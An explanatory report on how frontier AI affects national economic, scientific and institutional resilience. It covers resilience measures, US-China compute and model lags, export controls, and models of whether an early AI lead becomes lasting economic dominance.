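# How frontier AI capability affects the economic, scientific and institutional resilience of nations

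## What national resilience means, and how it differs from national advantage

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Businesses, laboratories and public bodies in the rest of the world use what those companies sell or give away. A country that uses frontier AI well may become richer, make discoveries faster and run its public services better. These gains do not necessarily make it better able to get through a crisis, and it can easily become less able to do so while achieving all of them.

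### Frontier AI and how countries reach it

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, distinguishes frontier AI systems from narrow tools by their breadth. Frontier systems plan, reason and coordinate across many kinds of mental work, whereas a narrow tool does one job, such as recognising images. The frontier advances, so a model that led last year may be a cheap alternative this year. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind.

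Most users pay to send requests over the internet to a model that runs on machines its provider controls, and never hold a copy themselves. The provider can therefore change the model, limit it or switch it off, and so can a government with authority over the provider. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

The other route is to download a model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", learned in training. If its developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can copy it and run it on their own machines. Nobody can take the copy back, but it does not improve after the download, and the best open-weight models trail the best rented ones.

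A country that downloads a model still needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest of 2010. Running a model also takes compute, and newer models do better on hard problems when they can use more of it to reason before answering. Two countries that download the same model but have very different stocks of chips will get very different amounts of work out of it.

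### What resilience means

Ecologists and disaster researchers argued over the meaning of "resilience" long before anyone applied the word to AI. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) separated two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist with the same basic relationships among the parts, even if population sizes keep fluctuating.

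A system can have a lot of resilience and very little stability, or the reverse. Holling describes a forest of fir, spruce and birch in which an insect, the budworm, multiplies after a run of dry years, kills much of the fir and then crashes. The forest is unstable, but the outbreaks keep the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, and the forest as a whole has lasted through them. The Great Lakes fisheries were stable but not resilient. Catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish stayed high for a long time under heavy fishing, then collapsed, and the fish did not come back when the fishing eased.

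A long run of steady, high output is weak evidence that a system could withstand a shock. Holling suspected that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch could itself reduce its resilience. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, applies this idea to societies. He argues that a planner who pushes up one measure of performance, such as GDP per head, often ends up with a system that does well until a shock arrives and then collapses quickly, while corrupt or autocratic systems that perform badly can be hard to dislodge. The argument is conceptual, with sketched curves in place of data, and it claims only that high performance frequently reduces resilience. It also exposes a problem with borrowing the concept from ecology, because an autocracy that outlives every crisis is resilient in Holling's sense. Assessing a nation's resilience therefore requires asking which of its functions survived.

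Rose (2018), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, distinguishes two kinds of economic resilience. Static resilience means keeping as much going as possible with the resources that remain, for example by substituting one input for another, drawing down stocks or moving to new premises. Dynamic resilience means investing in repair to recover sooner. The terms can be confusing because Rose's dynamic resilience, the speed of recovery, is close to what Holling called stability.

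Rose reports an estimate that businesses that relocated quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 avoided 72 percent of the potential losses from interruption. Rerouting ships, using up inventories and rescheduling production could avoid as much as 66 percent of the losses from a nine-month closure of a major American seaport. Both figures compare the outcome with a modelled worst case in which nobody adapts, so their accuracy depends on that model. Still, they suggest that much of a disaster's economic cost depends on what people do in the weeks after it.

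Researchers disagree about whether resilience includes prevention. Rose uses the word only for what happens after a shock, but accepts that people can build the capacity beforehand, for example by lining up alternative suppliers. The UK government's July 2025 action plan also includes anticipating and preventing harm. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, in which a resilient nation prepares in advance, keeps important functions going and recovers quickly. Holling points out that the old conditions may never return, so resilience also has to include adapting to new ones. A usable definition of national resilience is therefore a country's ability to keep its essential functions going through a shock, restore them quickly and adapt.

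### Putting a number on the loss

In 2003 Bruneau and colleagues, who were studying how communities cope with earthquakes, proposed a simple measure. As *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains, they plotted the quality of a service over time, Q(t), and took the area between normal performance and actual performance as the loss. With normal set at 100, that is

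$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right]\,dt$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of the shock and $t_1$ the moment when service is back to normal.

Suppose a shock cuts a payments network to 60 percent of normal service, which then recovers steadily over 10 days. The total loss is the area of a triangle 40 percentage points high and 10 days long, or ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-days. If a different shock cuts service only to 90 percent but it takes 60 days to recover steadily, the loss is ½ × 10 × 60 = 300 point-days, which is 50 percent larger even though the initial drop was smaller.

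The loss from a real breakdown rarely forms a neat triangle. Service may stay at its lowest level while engineers work out what has broken, so later researchers used a trapezoid. If the network in the first case stays at 60 percent for five days before recovery begins, those days add 5 × 40 = 200 to the loss and double the total. Time spent on diagnosis, or on arguing over what to switch to, can add as much to the loss as the repair time does.

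The measure has weaknesses. It gives the same score to one day at half service and fifty days at 99 percent, which is reasonable for a tax office but not for an ambulance service. It also needs an endpoint, but a country that settles into a new normal never returns to the old one. And because Q(t) is a percentage of the country's own normal, a rich country and a poor one can have exactly the same curve, however much each produces in ordinary times.

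One also has to decide which functions to plot on the vertical axis. A US presidential directive requires federal agencies to maintain eight "national essential functions" during an emergency. A broader list is more useful for studying the effects of AI on a whole country. An economy has to keep up output, jobs and public revenue, which may not recover together. Output might return to 100 while payrolls, and the taxes on them, stay down. Science has to produce knowledge, check it and absorb it, and absorbing it requires people who can understand and use other people's results. Public institutions have to decide cases, make rules and hold power to account.

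Output volume is a poor measure of several of these. If a scientific system doubled its output of papers but nobody checked them, publication counts would not show the loss. A court could clear its backlog by issuing rulings that no one has a real chance to contest. The National Academies found no standard metric for disaster resilience in 2011, and these examples suggest why one would be hard to agree on.

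### Advantage, security and sovereignty

National advantage is how much more a country can produce, discover or enforce than its rivals. Pruet and colleagues raise a question of advantage when they ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. National resilience is how well a country functions after a shock compared with how it functioned before.

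Resilience and advantage affect each other over time. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, treats AI competition as a long race for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that loses less to each accident keeps more of its gains, and Jackson argues that it could eventually overtake the country that led at the start. This can be true even if, as Schweitzer warns, high performance often reduces resilience. Redundancy may slow a country down in a calm year but put it ahead over a decade with several bad ones, though it is hard to estimate how many bad years to expect.

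National security means protection from threats. These once meant military attack, but now also include threats to energy, computer networks and the economy. Much security work aims to prevent shocks. A government might protect its data centres very well against sabotage but have no plan for recovering from a flood.

Sovereignty is the most contested of these words. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, describe the dominant view, which is that the more layers of the AI technology "stack" a country can build and own, the more sovereign it is. By that test only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, think controlling the full stack is infeasible for almost any country, because it runs from minerals and energy through chips and data to skilled people, with a few suppliers dominating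 at several points. For Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, sovereignty requires only the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. The most useful definition for this report is in *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, which treats sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and, if necessary, rearrange them.

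Which countries look strong depends on the definition. Tanner and colleagues put the European Union in the top group with the United States and China, since its members lead in every layer except computing hardware. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, places it among the blocs only beginning to reduce their dependence. The rankings probably differ because the first counts the layers in which a country leads, while Mulani stresses chokepoints, the parts of the supply chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. A bloc that leads in most layers is still vulnerable if lacking one can stop the rest.

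Mulani is also right to assess autonomy and resilience separately. A country could own every layer of its AI and still run all its hospitals on one domestic model in one data centre. It would be fully sovereign, but a single fire could shut down the hospitals' systems. Tanner and colleagues point out that home-built systems may be less resilient and less secure than international ones. But Stanford HAI warns that a government that settles for looser control over foreign systems may feel safer than it is, because the vendors keep the leverage.

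### Two imagined countries

Suppose that before frontier AI, Country A and Country B each produced 100 units of output a day. Country A builds its firms and agencies around the best model from a single foreign supplier, and its output rises to 110. Country B uses a mix of rented and open-weight models and pays to keep them interchangeable, and its output rises to 105. Country A has an advantage of 5 units a day, or 1,825 a year.

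The foreign supplier then cuts both countries off. Country A's output falls to 90, below the 100 it produced before, because its firms have let go of the staff and abandoned the procedures that produced the 100. Output takes 100 days to recover while the firms find a replacement and adapt to it. Measured as before, but in units of output, the loss is ½ × 20 × 100 = 1,000. Country B falls to 100 and recovers in 20 days, a loss of 50.

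Country B is far more resilient to this shock, but Country A still ends the year 875 units ahead. The numbers are invented, but they show that a less resilient country can be richer even in the year of the shock. The result depends on recovery time. If Country A needs 200 days to recover instead of 100, Country B finishes 125 units ahead. Annual totals also don't show the low point. Even with a 100-day recovery, Country A spends 50 days below its pre-AI output, which matters a great deal if the missing output is medicine.

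The example may assume too much damage, because Country A's loss depends on how quickly it can switch suppliers. If it could switch in a week, it would lose only 70 units, not much more than Country B. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) argues that substitutes exist more often than people think, citing a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist in three-quarters of concentrated trade. But that figure describes trade in general, and very few companies make frontier models. Even if another supplier exists, Country A's contracts, software and staff may not be ready for the switch.

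Country A can become safer without giving up its better model. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, advise buyers to widen their choices while keeping access to frontier systems. Suppose a fallback, an alternative that Country A keeps ready, costs one unit a day and reduces the loss from a cutoff to Country B's 50. The fallback then costs 365 units a year and saves 950 per cutoff, so it is worth having if cutoffs come more often than about once every 2.6 years. If cutoffs last longer than the example supposes, it is worth having even when they are less frequent.

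If a flood hits both countries instead and the AI services stay up, Country A may well recover first. It has more output to put into rebuilding, which is what Rose means by dynamic resilience, and a better model to help plan the work. So a country can be vulnerable to losing its AI supplier and still be more resilient than its neighbour to almost any other shock.

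## How concentrated frontier capability is, and how long a lead lasts

In the two-country example, Country A's better model gave it 5 more units of output a day than Country B. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call this kind of gap the "frontier premium", meaning the difference in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the premium is near zero, a country gives up little by running a model it has downloaded. If it is large, the companies and governments that control the best models have something others will find hard to replace.

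The advantage of the best model over a free one depends on the work. A free model may summarise letters just as well but be useless to a laboratory.

### Who holds the frontier

No leading AI company stays ahead for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

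Joining the leading group is much harder than changing places within it, because of the compute it takes. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has as much computing capacity as about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and several American companies have owned the record-holding site. A company can also use a site it doesn't own, as Anthropic does with SpaceX's Colossus 1.

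Concentration by country is more extreme. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that two countries control about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Together, these figures would give the United States roughly 80 percent, China 10 percent and everyone else 10 percent, though the three sources may not be counting the same chips.

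The gap between individual laboratories is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The gap is presumably smaller because American compute is spread over more companies and uses. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A country with fewer chips can therefore partly compensate by concentrating them.

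China also does better on other inputs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, and that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but that comparison leaves out heavy spending by the Chinese state.

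Companies also have stronger models than the ones they release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model so that they could improve their cyber defences. The public version, Fable, was more limited. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. If American companies become more cautious about releasing models, the gap between American and Chinese public models could shrink even as the gap between the two countries' strongest models grows.

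### From a score gap to a number of months

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a simple way to convert points into time:

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

At 14 points a year, a gap of 5 points equals 12 × 5/14, or a little over four months. This is how long ago, on trend, the leader stood where the follower stands now, not how long the follower needs to catch up. If both gain 14 points a year, the follower stays about four months behind indefinitely. If the follower gains 20, the gap shrinks by 6 points a year and closes in ten months. The conversion also assumes a steady pace at the frontier. If the leader sped up to 20 points a year, the same 5 points would equal only three months.

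Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October. China may well have been catching up, but scores also bunch together when a test has too few hard questions. If the leader scores 98 out of 100 and the follower 95, the gap is only three points, but the follower fails two and a half times as often.

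The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a better method. It finds the older frontier model that a newer open-weight model matches and counts the months between their releases. Clark (2026) reports its cybersecurity results in *Import AI 465*. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, performed most like an Anthropic model released 4.3 months earlier. On a long task that required chaining many skills, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

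In November 2026, Wang estimated the overall American lead over China at six to nine months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025. That prediction was too early, but the paper's main argument, that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute even if Chinese models caught up, has held up so far.

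### Kimi K3 and the difference between tasks

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. Clark found that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the best American models of the time on the benchmarks that companies usually publish. Someone choosing a model from those scores might have concluded that the frontier premium was small.

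A week after Kimi K3's release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment that found the model well behind the leading American models at carrying out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

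The assessment was preliminary and used few tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes last updated the results on August 12, before several newer models came out.

The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American models' advantage over Kimi K3 in this kind of work is large for a government or security company with special access to them, but for an ordinary customer with bad intentions it may be much smaller than the difference in scores, or even negative.

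A large gap in scores can still mean a lead of only a few months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. At that pace, going from 17 steps to 28.5 would take about five months. This estimate is rough because the steps vary in difficulty and the count stops at 32, but it is consistent with the lag that AISI measured for other open-weight models.

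The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model does well on general tests but much worse on this one because it was distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. American models usually refuse to help with attacks, so a developer who copied from them would collect few examples. Clark suspects instead that Moonshot tuned the model to the popular benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. If distillation is responsible, the gap should be largest where American models refuse to answer, whereas tuning should also produce a gap on harmless tasks that are new to the model.

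### Why the lead might last, and why it might not

Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four possible futures. In one, "Chokepoint World", the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. Extra compute keeps producing much better models, export controls preserve the American lead in chips, and the laboratories keep their methods secret and prevent distillation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers compute the most important factor, but even in its scenario where America wins, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028.

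The evidence on chips is strong. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's best chips using equipment from the United States and its allies, and since 2022 the United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. China's main alternative is Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

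Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the visible cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be about 12 percent. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

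The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. Chinese models are only six to nine months behind American ones, so something has been making up most of the difference. How long the American lead lasts depends on what that is and whether the United States can stop it.

Better algorithms are one candidate. In testimony to Congress, Chan describes how Chinese developers have cut the compute their models need. Some models activate only part of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek has found a way to use less compute for "attention", the operation by which a model relates each piece of a text to the others, and other Chinese labs have adopted it. Export controls can't stop this progress. But American labs can read the same papers, and a technique that halves the compute everyone needs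 doesn't change a ninefold advantage in chips. Better algorithms threaten the frontier premium more than the leader's rank, because they make any given level of ability cheaper to reach, and last year's level is good enough for many tasks.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because export controls only restricted shipments to China. They are renting about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a dozen times what Horinger has, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The article forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

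In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. A scandal over remote access to Nvidia chips prompted the rule, according to Bresnick and colleagues (2026) in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The rule, in force since November 19, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to Nvidia chips entirely.

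But the controls can also loosen. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington has both tightened and loosened controls within a single year, so how long the lead lasts depends partly on American trade policy.

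Copying can also shorten a lead. Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute is real and lasting, but calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can distil them, steal their weights or learn the methods behind them. Frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a determined state. Distillation is especially hard to prevent, because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers its outputs, and a rival can pose as a customer. Researchers can also take methods with them when they leave, and Wang notes that many of the researchers in American labs come from China. But copying may do more to keep a follower close than to put it ahead, because a lab that trains on a rival's outputs has to wait for the rival to build the better model.

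Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and the American labs moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, and puts the lead at nine months, up from three to six. Ahmed (2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The new rule can hardly have lengthened the lead that much yet, because it is only a few weeks old and developers need months to train a model. Nine months is also within the range that Wang gave before the rule came out.

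### Chinese models on American machines

The frontier premium could fall even if the United States keeps its lead in capability, because Chinese developers publish so many of their models. American infrastructure helps these models spread. US companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and China can't make enough of its own to serve users abroad. Bresnick and colleagues found at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that run DeepSeek's latest model for customers. The November rule targets Chinese companies' use of chips and does not stop an American company from running a Chinese model on its own chips.

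American businesses use these models too. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, described by The Record, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. It says companies large and small choose Chinese open-weight models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs regard this as a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work.

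These choices are better evidence about the premium than benchmark scores, because the companies are spending their own money and could easily buy the American models instead. For at least some of their work, the best model is evidently not worth the extra price. They may still pay for it on harder tasks, and low prices could mean that Chinese developers are willing to earn little while they win customers.

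### What would show the premium growing or shrinking

The first Chinese models trained entirely under the November rule should help show why the lag has shrunk. If they are six to ten months behind by AISI's method, as Chinese models were in 2025, rented chips probably mattered a lot. If the lag stays at four to seven months or falls, better algorithms and copying are likelier explanations. Results on long tasks deserve more attention than results on short ones, because the open-weight models have trailed most on long tasks.

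The record for the largest data centre doubles every seven months, so China's biggest sites have to double just as fast to stay at 7 percent of the record. A main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. News of a breakthrough in Chinese memory production would therefore be weak evidence that the overall gap was narrowing, unless the chips had improved as well.

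The premium depends as much on how developers release their models as on how capable those models are. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, or licensed them more strictly, the premium would rise for every country that relies on open models, even if China's best systems stayed as close to America's as before. It would also rise if American labs pulled further ahead on long, difficult tasks and sold access to the better models. If they pulled ahead but kept those models to themselves, other countries would have no easy way to tell.

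## Whether an early lead grows into lasting economic dominance

Chinese AI models trail American ones by several months. What a delay like that costs a country depends on how fast the leading economy is growing. Suppose a follower always produces what the leader produced $D$ years earlier, and both grow at a steady rate $g$. The ratio of their outputs is then

$$\frac{Y_L}{Y_F} = e^{gD}$$

If a follower trails the leader by two years and both economies grow 3 percent a year, the leader produces 1.06 times as much as the follower. At 30 percent growth it produces 1.8 times as much, and at 100 percent 7.4 times. (These are continuous rates, so 100 percent means that output multiplies by 2.7 each year.) The follower grows as fast as the leader in each case, but the same two-year lag creates a larger gap in output when growth is faster.

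Economic dominance depends on the lag in output, which can be much longer than the lag in AI models. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models the output lag for poor countries. In its scenario, machines take over a rising share of all tasks, and growth in the leading economies climbs towards 18 percent a year over 15 years. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. At the end of 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Compounding 18 percent growth over the ten-year lag gives nearly the same answer as the full model, because it multiplies output by 5.2.

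Wages and prices alone can cause poor countries to automate later than rich ones. A firm automates a job once a machine is cheaper than a worker. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, firms in the poor country will automate about ten years later (3 × log₂10). Coefficient Giving bases its ten-year figure mainly on how slowly earlier technologies spread. The smartphone took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

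If a follower's growth speeds up a fixed number of years after the leader's, the ratio of their incomes doesn't keep rising. If growth stays high, the leader's income settles at about five times the follower's. If growth later falls back, the ratio shrinks, because the follower keeps growing fast for a while after the leader has slowed. But this can take a long time. Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

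### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The leader could pull away for good if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI might have this effect. At present, a country that produces more can't quickly turn the extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, it could. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output:

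$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader starts with twice the follower's output, growing at 4 percent a year while the follower grows at 2 percent. The leader produces six times as much as the follower after 20 years and 26 times as much after 24. In year 25 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so a shortage of energy or raw materials would have to slow the real economy before then.

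Trade complicates the argument because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and it would need more than half to outgrow a bloc of all other countries. Davidson finds a share that large plausible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73 percent. Multiplying the share itself by eight would give more than total world output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

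No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print them. Davidson answers that a country with most of the world's output could withstand a temporary slump, or could reduce its trade gradually.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. The leader has to discover things, whereas others can copy them. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to, say, German manufacturers, and the new robots would be made in Germany. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to block many such sales and accept lower output at home. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only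 through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that ideas leak at human speed. If a country's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, it makes 50 years of ordinary progress in the six months that foreign engineers take to reverse-engineer one of its products, so their copy is obsolete by the time it works. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know anything worth stealing.

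Davidson objected that the foreign engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if every country had comparable AI, but he was imagining a leader whose AI was months ahead during extremely fast progress. Davidson then conceded that a German company using six-month-old Chinese AI might be too slow. They still disagree about how soon factories and robots could multiply that fast, and about whether the leader would sell its best AI to foreigners who could use it to copy everything else. Several competing companies probably would sell it, though a single company with government backing might not.

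### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this dispute. It defines a country as having a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do will close the gap in time to matter. The definition depends on the direction of the gap, not its size, so a small self-reinforcing lead qualifies but an enormous shrinking one doesn't. Resilience is a separate matter, since a follower in this position could keep its hospitals and courts running through every crisis and still fall further behind.

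The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The technology gap, $\Delta x$, measures how productive each unit of labour is, whether the labour is human or AI. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, measures how widely each economy uses AI. For each economy $z = \ln(1 + \eta a)$, where $a$ is the number of AI agents per human worker and $\eta$ is how productive an agent is compared with a person. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, covers chips, data centres and the energy to run them. The gap in income per head, $\Delta y$, follows from the others:

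$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in ordinary capital per head, such as buildings and machinery, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, $\Delta\kappa$ and $\Delta y$ both equal $\Delta x + \Delta z$. If hardware is scarce, $\Delta h$ replaces $\Delta z$, because a country can't use AI without machines to run it.

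Three equations give the yearly change in each gap, which the dots denote:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
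| $\lambda_x$ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if rivals copy, positive if better AI speeds up further improvement | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | The same for deployment, always negative because markets saturate and rivals catch up | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | The same for hardware, also always negative | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | Learning by doing: how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
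| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How strongly higher income adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| $\eta$ | Productivity of an AI agent relative to a human worker | 1 to 16 |
| $\delta$ | Yearly depreciation of ordinary capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, only the feedback between the gaps matters. If $\lambda_x$ were −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. Depreciation matters only when investment responds slowly, in which case the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate $\delta$.

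### Two tests for whether the gap widens

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined worlds. In one, the "stable gap", all three $\lambda$ values are −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05.

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful, and hold the technology gap at 1. Better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, and catch-up removes 15 percent of that gap each year, so it settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7. Learning by doing then adds 0.2 × 2.7, or about 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15. The gap widens. In general, when technology doesn't reinforce itself ($\lambda_x$ is negative), gaps widen with plentiful hardware if

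$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

In the stable gap world, the leader would pull away. Rivals copy its technology and catch up in using it, but the leader's loop of use and improvement is faster than both (0.08 for the loop against 0.0225 for catching up).

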